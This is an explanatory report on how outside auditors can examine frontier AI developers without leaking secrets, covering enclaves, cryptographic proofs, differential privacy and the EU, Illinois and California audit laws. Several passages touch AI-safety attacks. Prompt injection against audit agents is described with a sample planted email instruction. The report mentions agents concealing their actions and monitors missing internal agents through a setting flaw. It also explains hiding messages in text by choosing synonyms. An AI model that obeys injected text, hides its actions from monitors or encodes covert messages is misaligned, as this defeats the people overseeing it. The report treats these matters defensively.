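A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run. In a language designed for information-flow control, the programmer labels the data, and the compiler rejects code that could break the label rules. The best-known example is Jif, an extension of Java that uses decentralised labels. If a Jif program copies a developer's secret score into a public variable, the compiler reports an error, unless the programmer has marked the copy as a declassification and that part of the program has the developer's authority. Jif also catches implicit flows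 by forbidding changes to public variables inside an `if` statement that tests a secret.

Researchers used Jif to write Askarov and Sabelfeld's poker program, an email program and an electronic voting system called Civitas, but the language never spread far beyond universities. Programmers had to learn its labels, annotate their code and work around a compiler that rejected some harmless programs. Most Java libraries had no labels.

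In *FlowNotation*, Cassel, Huang and Jia (2019) tried to reduce this burden for the widely used language C. Programmers label data by adding short notes to ordinary code, and a translator turns each label into a separate data type, so that a standard C compiler reports a leak as a type error. The notes can also fix the order of steps. In one example, a program computes whether Alice or Bob is richer without revealing either balance. A note requires Alice's balance to pass through an encoding function and then a secure comparison, and the compiler rejects code that skips a step. In tests on several cryptographic libraries, the method found subtle flaws.

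An auditor's publishing software could use the same technique to prevent scores from becoming public before a reviewer has approved them. But the programmer decides which functions to trust, so the code would still compile if the `review` function approved every report without checking it.

### Sending the question to the data

In a remote query system, the auditor sends code to the developer and gets back only an approved result. The developer first supplies mock data with the same structure as the real data, and the auditor writes a program and tests it on the mock data. The developer then reviews the program. Once approved, the program serves as an escape hatch, and the developer's server runs it on the real data.

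The non-profit OpenMined built a system of this kind called PySyft. Its first large pilot grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. According to OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four outside researchers queried logs from the recommendation systems of Dailymotion and LinkedIn without seeing the logs themselves, and the pilot ended in November 2023.

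PySyft also protected individual users through differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two logs that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the noisy query. For every set of possible answers O, the method guarantees that

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O).

If the number ε is small, the answers look almost the same whether or not the log includes any one person. When someone asks several questions, the ε values for those questions add up, and PySyft capped the total at a "privacy budget" that each company had set.

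This protection suits some audit questions much better than others. For a count to which each person adds at most one, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the answer will typically be off by about 10. That hardly matters if 5,000 users triggered a filter, but it makes the answer useless if only three did. Auditors often look for such rare events. The noise also does little to protect a company's own secrets. If the developer considers the total of 5,000 confidential, it has to refuse the query, because the noisy answer reveals the total almost exactly.

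OpenMined overstated the pilot's results when it concluded that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. The pilot covered statistics about user logs, but an AI audit may need transcripts or activations. The researchers also had to trust each company to run their code on the real and complete data.

### Secure enclaves

Enclaves can address some of that distrust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that stays inside the hardware. The chip also uses a permanent secret from its manufacturer to sign an "attestation", a statement that includes a hash of the software inside the enclave. Changing the software changes the hash, so an outsider can compare it with the expected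 value before sending any data.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an auditor can use an enclave to keep secrets from each other:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both check its attestation.
2. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The auditor uploads the test questions and the code that uses them.
3. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.
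4. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

Code can itself contain trade secrets, so either party may black out parts of it. The system then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* on a first trial in 2024, which used public material in place of real secrets. Anthropic supplied the model GPT-2, and the British AI Safety Institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

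Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. The system ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

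Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that nobody could check against the approved list, and removing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

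An enclave's privacy normally depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not conspiring against the user. In this pilot, the cloud company also owned the model, and the testers wanted to hide their questions from the model's owner. The company's physical access to the machine makes this more serious. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to stop software attacks, not physical tampering, so users must separately assess where the machine is located. A neutral company's data centre would protect the auditor better, but the developer would then have to send its weights there.

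Enclaves also enforce only an upper limit on what is disclosed, not a minimum. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so a developer that hosts it can stop a test. If only the auditor receives the results, though, the developer has to decide whether to stop the test without seeing the score.

Enclaves slow ordinary tests slightly and deep ones more. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that enclaves on Nvidia's newer B200 chips slowed well-configured models by 1–3%, badly configured ones by 30–40% and training by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

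Reading a model's activations inside an enclave causes a larger slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain measured a slowdown of 33–38% when it tried this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. Most of the delay arose because the software for copying activations makes the processor issue every operation separately, and each instruction must cross an encrypted connection. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, think better software could remove some of the delay. A slowdown of a third would rarely prevent an audit. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

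### Proofs that a test was run

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model earned a particular score, without trust in a chip manufacturer and without revealing the model. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights W without disclosing them. If c is the commitment, T the test and s the claimed score, the developer proves that

there is a W such that commit(W) = c and score(W, T) = s.

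The commitment scheme prevents the developer from substituting another model later. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about W beyond what the score itself implies.

Models spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers, so many proof systems rely on a quick way to check a long sum. Suppose the developer has committed to four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, whose total is 17, but claims a total of 18. The auditor asks for a straight-line formula that gives the sum of the first two numbers at z = 0 and the sum of the last two at z = 1. The true sums are 8 and 9, so the true formula is 8 + z. To support the false total, the developer must send a different formula, such as 8 + 2z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 18.

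Two different lines meet at most at one point. The auditor picks a random z, say 4, where the false line gives 16 and the true one gives 12. The developer must now defend the claim that two numbers add up to 16, when they actually add up to 12. Another round reduces this to a claim about a single value, which the auditor checks against the commitment. This "sumcheck" method needs only 20 rounds for about a million numbers. Real systems choose z from an enormous range, so a false claim almost never passes.

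Checking a proof is fast, but producing one is slow. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, measured an existing system that took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens of GPT-2's work, which the model itself did in less than a tenth of a second. By splitting the proof into parts that run at the same time, they made it up to 6.84 times faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collect results for larger models:

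| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over a 2,048-token text | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| One step of light fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Parts of one 512-token pass, on inputs the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Text generation by Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second |

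The systems use different hardware and security settings, so the figures are not directly comparable. The third row is closest to what an audit needs, because its proof shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed result. At that speed, a test with 1,000 such inputs would take about 36 hours on one chip, which is slow but practical for a short, fixed test. A test in which an agent works for days would produce far more text.

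In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined sold proofs of this kind, and judged that such proofs still required research and development. The fastest result in the table, from the company Attestable, suggests that proving times are falling quickly. Other methods save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a model's calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the faster method's proofs include some of the model's activations and weights, which a developer may want to keep secret.

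Anyone can check a proof, so proofs could support the second release as well as the first. A newspaper could confirm a published score without access to the model. However, a proof about a committed model does not show that customers or employees use that model. A developer could commit to an unusually well-behaved checkpoint and give a valid proof of its high score. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove that a random sample of its everyday answers came from the committed model.

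### AI agents that read the evidence

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to review material that people have no time to read. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to leave much of their analysis to agents that were often unreliable. Such an agent could copy a secret into the wrong file. It could also obey instructions hidden in the text it reads (prompt injection). Prompt injection is a particular danger in an audit because a misbehaving model may have written the transcripts the agent reads.

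Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, applies information-flow control to this problem. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records before any tool runs.

Suppose an auditor asks for the number of transcripts in which an agent concealed its actions. The second model outputs yes or no for each transcript, and the program counts the yeses. A transcript that contains the words "email this file to the following address" cannot make the program send an email, because the program has no step that sends one. The total keeps a label showing that it depends on the developer's secrets, so the software can block its release until someone authorises it.

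CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails and other documents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Microsoft's FIDES also labels an agent's data by secrecy and trustworthiness. It keeps untrusted text from the planning model, but a separate model can read that text and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

Neither system can ensure that the answers are right. Text in a transcript might cause the second model to report wrongly that an agent concealed nothing, which would make the total too low. The label would rightly mark the total as untrustworthy but would not fix it. An auditor would still need to read a random sample of transcripts to estimate how often the agents were wrong.

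### Rooms, laptops and contracts

Fixed queries and proofs work only for questions someone has thought to ask. In March, METR's investigator at Anthropic found that changing a single setting made the company's software misclassify internal agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Auditors need to explore to find such problems, and developers then rely on physical and contractual controls.

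Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than remote access, because the developer does not have to expose passwords or model internals over the internet. They suggest company-managed laptops, secure review rooms, escorts, activity logs and a check of any material that leaves the building. Other industries already work this way. The European Central Bank's inspectors receive a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems. In some American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's computers and may not take copies away.

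In May 2026, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a fuller list of controls. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, with support from Google. Three of the risks they cover show how the controls fit together:

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contractual controls |
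|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves; systems that block exports | Vetting of staff; review of session logs | Duty to destroy data; protection of intellectual property |
| Stolen passwords | Hardware security keys; minimal permissions | Security training; monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches; a security assessment before access begins |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Passwords that expire automatically | Regular checks; a checklist for ending access | A fixed end date |

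Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. This makes sense for protecting a model on the developer's own computers, but it gives auditors little protection from the developer. If auditors write their notes on a company laptop that records their activity, the company may learn which problem they suspect before they finish investigating it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) similarly argued that evaluation methods in general protected evaluators' secrets especially poorly. An agreement could reduce the problem by giving auditors an encrypted workspace that the developer cannot read, and by checking only what they take out of it.

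Secure devices and facilities cannot control what auditors remember. Developers can vet auditors beforehand and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. For example, some senior American bank examiners may not accept paid work from a bank for one year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues point out that strict rules like these could make auditors less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. But cooling-off periods make auditing a less attractive job, and few organisations are qualified to do it.

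### What software cannot check

Software can check a score against an approved formula because both are exactly defined, but a free-text report has no such formula. Its author may have seen hundreds of secrets, and any sentence might reveal one in new words. An AI reviewer might catch such a leak but is not guaranteed to.

A harmless-looking report can carry a hidden message. If an author can choose between two synonyms at 20 points in the text, the choices can encode any of about a million (2²⁰) messages. Honest auditors would not do this, but because it is possible, no automatic check can guarantee that free text reveals only what the policy permits.

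The division of labour might therefore look like this:

| Release | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | The agreed code ran on the committed model, and only the score came out | Whether the test is any good, and whether this is the right model |
| Statistics from logs | The developer approved the query, and the answers stayed within the privacy budget | Whether the logs are complete, and whether the totals are too revealing |
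| Transcripts read on site | Who opened which file, and when | Whether the selection is fair, and whether the files contain users' private data |
| Notes taken off site | File types, sizes and known secret phrases | Whether the contents reveal anything else |
| Written report | The required people approved it in the right order and on time | Whether each passage is confidential, accurate and necessary |
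| Conversations and memories | Almost nothing | Whom to trust with access |

An auditor could make the reviewer's job easier by putting scores, counts and dates into fixed fields that software fills in and checks, so that the reviewer reads only the explanation around them. Software could also enforce the reviewer's deadline. If the parties gave the finished report to a neutral server, the server could publish it automatically on the agreed date, with only the redactions the reviewer had approved by then.

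## What does the law say about who decides?

Software can check that the right person approved a redaction, but it cannot give anyone the authority to approve one. In 2026, that authority came mostly from private contracts. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can compel a developer to give them access to its models, and an Illinois law will give auditors a right of access from 2028. Neither law lets an auditor make the final decision about what the public learns.

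### What the EU can compel

The AI Act gives its strongest powers over the first release to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that these developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate an EU-wide risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code.

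A developer that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission must first show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. However, it describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when discussion is not enough.

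The Act left open how deep the access could go. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July and came into force in August, lets access extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Access may include everything the developer's own employees can reach, which is roughly what OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators in September. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Private auditors who work on a company's laptops have no comparable protection.

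Two rules limit these requests. The regulation requires the access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 78 of the AI Act allows authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary for their task. These rules make least release a legal requirement, and they have the same drawback when an evaluator does not yet know what to look for. Authorities must also delete the data once they no longer need them. A developer that thinks a request goes too far can ask the EU courts to annul it, as with other binding Commission decisions, but the request normally stays in force while the case is pending.

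The Commission also chooses the experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. That could count against METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all made agreements with OpenAI in 2026 and are among the few organisations with experience of this work. Developers may object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

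### What the EU lets the public see

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system that sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The Commission and its experts are in effect a security level between the developer and the public. Article 78 obliges them to protect trade secrets and source code, so an expert who finds a problem reports it to the Commission and cannot publish the secret evidence on their own.

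The regulation has a detailed procedure for disputes about what is confidential. It applies to documents that the Commission gathers for proceedings that may end in a fine. If a developer marks a paragraph about its training data as secret, the Commission can set deadlines for the developer to justify the claim, supply a redacted version and describe each deletion without revealing its content. If the developer misses the deadlines, the Commission may treat the paragraph as not confidential.

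If the developer meets the deadlines but the Commission disagrees with the claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the Commission gives the developer a week to object. It may then issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week later. The developer could use that week to go to court.

The example policy for Transluce needed a judge to decide whether a redaction was justified, and here the Commission fills that role. The developer must also prove its claim of trade secrecy. This should discourage excessive claims, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identified as a challenge for enforcing the Act. But the Commission also brings the case against the developer, so it is not a neutral judge, and the outside check comes from the courts.

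Another part of the regulation resembles a security level with named readers. A developer that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, some of which may contain a competitor's secrets. The Commission may show the unredacted documents to a small number of outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the developer, who must not pass the contents on to the developer. They must also tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer, or with another company in the same market, during the investigation or the three years after it. Developers reportedly sought a stricter condition from embedded evaluators, a ban on working for a competitor.

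The largest gap is that the regulation does not require the Commission to publish what it finds when it evaluates a model, even with full access to the model's weights. In April 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, objected in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft had no provisions on publishing the outcomes of evaluations. He asked for a duty to publish redacted summaries. The Commission adopted some of his other suggestions, such as making experts declare their interests, but did not include this duty in the final regulation.

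### The EU's code of practice

The Commission's powers do not directly help an auditor the developer hires. The terms for those auditors are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code.

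Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. They may skip the tests only if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, evaluators should receive "adequate" access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which protects the evaluators' secrets. But the developer makes the first judgement about which access is appropriate, and the terms on external evaluation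 name no one an evaluator can appeal to.

The code defines an independent evaluator as one free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions", partly through safeguards in the contract. That wording does not clearly cover publication. METR's June agreement with OpenAI, for example, left METR free to reach its own conclusions but not always to publish them. An evaluator who needs confidential material must also agree to protect it, so the details of that agreement still matter.

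Developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective. The AI Office receives the fuller reports, so it can compare them with the public versions. It also receives reports of serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, the first report is due within five days.

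### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither requires an independent audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under both laws, the developer therefore decides whether an auditor sees anything.

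SB 53 restricts what a developer may remove from the documents it must publish. A redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must also describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules cover the developer's own documents and do not give an outside auditor the right to publish a report.

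California has since begun to regulate auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures the legislature passed in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Standards could eventually specify how much an auditor must see before signing a report, but as described, the measures determine who may carry out an audit and do not require any developer to undergo one.

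### The Illinois audit

Illinois has gone furthest. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin in January 2028. They will apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

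The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, including the rule that the developer follow its own published safety framework. This is narrower than checking whether the models are safe, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and receive a good report.

The act sets a minimum for the first release. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. The developer may impose security rules that make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict notes and copies, and require confidentiality. The auditor may accept a fee, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

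The developer controls the second release, within limits. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only on the same grounds as in California. These are narrower than the grounds in Transluce's contract, which lets OpenAI request the removal of any non-public information.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company skipped a risk assessment it had promised for an internal model. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules. The company could redact technical details about the model if they were trade secrets, but the act gives it no right to redact the finding because it is embarrassing. Unlike Apollo's contract, the act makes the company's motives irrelevant, because it permits only redactions that are necessary to protect one of the listed interests.

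The act has a serious gap because it creates no procedure for checking whether a redaction was necessary, and the state receives the same redacted report as the public. Even when the state's Attorney General or emergency management agency asks for access, the developer may redact the report on the same grounds. However, another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The legislators apparently expected the state to obtain full copies in some cases, but they did not specify how.

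Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to publish a report that complies with the act. A court would then decide whether a redaction was lawful. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An auditor whose findings were left out of the published report could not sue under the act. It could alert the Attorney General, but its confidentiality agreement might make it reluctant to explain what was missing.

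The same route would probably apply if a developer refused to hand over documents. The act penalises companies that fail to have an audit "as required", and the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not count. No court will consider that argument until the audits begin.

### Federal proposals and promises

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives auditors no rights unless it becomes law. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit, however, because SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law instead if the state has approved that law as a substitute. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois.

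The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under a September 2026 accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made general commitments on safety, and in early December they added dates. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by the end of January.

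A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, whatever the contract allows, even if it then shows the auditor almost nothing. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the list of deadlines contains no terms on what they may see or publish.

### Trade secrets and unauthorised release

Trade-secret law helps explain why developers treat release to an auditor differently from release to the public. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A developer can show a secret to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection, but loses it permanently once the secret appears in a public report.

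Disclosing a trade secret without the owner's consent can lead to a lawsuit. Federal law makes an exception for people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Both a developer's employees and an auditor's staff could use this exception. It does not cover telling a journalist, and it may not cover reporting a danger when no one is suspected of breaking the law.

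State laws on AI add protection for some employees. In Illinois, from 2027, a developer may not punish staff who handle serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's AI law, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the state's emergency management agency, the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. California's law has a similar list, and neither list includes outside auditors.

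If a company's published framework promised continuous monitoring, the engineer who knows that the company switched off a monitor for two days could report this to the Attorney General with legal protection. These provisions would not apply if the engineer told an embedded auditor without permission, although the auditor might be better able to judge how much the lapse mattered.

European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act, and those rules cover contractors as well as employees. They also allow people to go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The EU's directive on trade secrets also protects someone who reveals misconduct in order to serve the public interest.

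### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. In October 2026, the company confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what the researchers had shared.

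Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident at the company's invitation. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In their joint letter, the researchers said Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

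The two accounts do not entirely contradict each other, because someone whose job includes talking to an auditor can still tell the auditor more than the employer permits. Outsiders can't judge whether Korbak did this, because the public accounts don't include what he told METR or what OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI's statement refers to company policies, which can forbid much more than trade-secret law does.

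Whistleblower law might not help the researchers much. Illinois's protections had not yet taken effect, and California's do not list auditors among the recipients of protected disclosures. If OpenAI had assigned Korbak to speak to METR, he could argue that the company had consented to at least some disclosures, but that argument depends on his authority at work, not on whether he was exposing a danger. A written rule stating which employees could release what to METR would have let both sides check whether the conversations complied with it.

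### Who decides under each law

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Gap" marks a question that the law or promise leaves open.

| Law or promise | Status | Who decides the first release? | Who decides the second release? | Who hears appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (evaluations by the Commission) | In force; formal powers available since 2 August 2026 | The Commission, within the limits of necessity | The Commission, within its confidentiality duties. Gap: no duty to publish results | The EU courts |
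| EU code of practice | Voluntary; most leading developers have signed | The developer, which must give "adequate" access | The developer, for its own summaries. Gap: the evaluator's report may depend on its contract | Gap: the terms on external evaluation name nobody |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer; no audit required | The developer, for its own documents, on listed grounds | Gap: no special procedure, but the Attorney General can sue |
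| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | The developer; no audit required | The developer, for its own documents | The Attorney General can sue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in January 2028 | The law sets a minimum; the developer sets security rules | The developer, on listed grounds | Gap: no special procedure, but the Attorney General can sue |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | No legal effect yet | No legal effect yet | No legal effect yet |
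| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Gap: the deadlines set no terms of access | Gap: the deadlines set no terms of publication | Gap: a board committee is to review compliance, but auditors have no stated right of appeal |

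## Who should decide what counts as an acceptable release?

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's monitoring software misses a third of the company's internal AI agents. The auditor asks to read the software's source code to find out why, and later wants to publish the figure. The developer objects both times, because the code would help a rival and an attacker would learn from the figure what share of the agents go unwatched.

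The code belongs to the first release and the figure to the second, and whoever is best at judging one release may not be good at judging the other. The judge could be the developer, the auditor, an independent committee of the developer's board, a standards body, or a regulator or court.

### The developer

Only the developer knows which of its files contain secrets. An outsider might read the monitoring code without noticing that one line reveals how the company divides its computers between projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) bases the industry's case on this kind of knowledge. It presents outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, with developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. It adds that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, that technical standards are lacking,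 and that some tests require intellectual property or equipment that a company cannot safely share.

The developer also bears most of the commercial loss if a secret leaks. But an unfavorable report would hurt it too, so it has a reason to call damaging facts secret. Even an honest developer can misjudge what an auditor needs. The Frontier Model Forum itself notes that repeating a developer's tests often reveals subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in the original work. A developer that hasn't noticed a mistake has no reason to release the material that would expose it.

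Developers reply that they have promised to limit their own power. According to Constantin, OpenAI's September principles call for access that lets assessors challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. The principles also define a safety claim as a specific assertion that can be tested against evidence and is stated with its assumptions and limits. This definition could provide a fair rule for the first release, under which a developer that claims to monitor all its agents would have to show the auditor the evidence.

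For the second release, OpenAI's principles let developers request redactions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that his company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two critics of this idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

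Chiodo's position seems too strict, since an unredacted report could reveal a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because a promise not to redact for the wrong reason means little if the developer alone judges its reasons. The developer needs a chance to identify its secrets before either release, but it can have that chance without making the final decision.

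### The auditor

An auditor can best judge what evidence it needs to support its conclusions. In the example, the auditor may realise that a written description of the monitoring software won't explain why some agents escape it. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

The most detailed proposal for giving auditors more control comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In their September paper on embedded assessments, they recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for denying any further request.

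For the second release, the evaluator would keep editorial control and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would then tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and the developer would publish how it plans to act on the recommendations. Serious or unresolved safety problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

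Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues cite the Forum for minimum requirements for independence, which include editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a ban on payments that depend on the result.

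Editorial control is of limited use to an auditor who has seen too little evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

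Developers can object that an auditor loses much less than the developer does when a trade secret leaks, and may not recognise what is secret. Critics of the industry worry instead that auditors will publish too little. Edwards calls giving auditors desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo describes auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees as friends.

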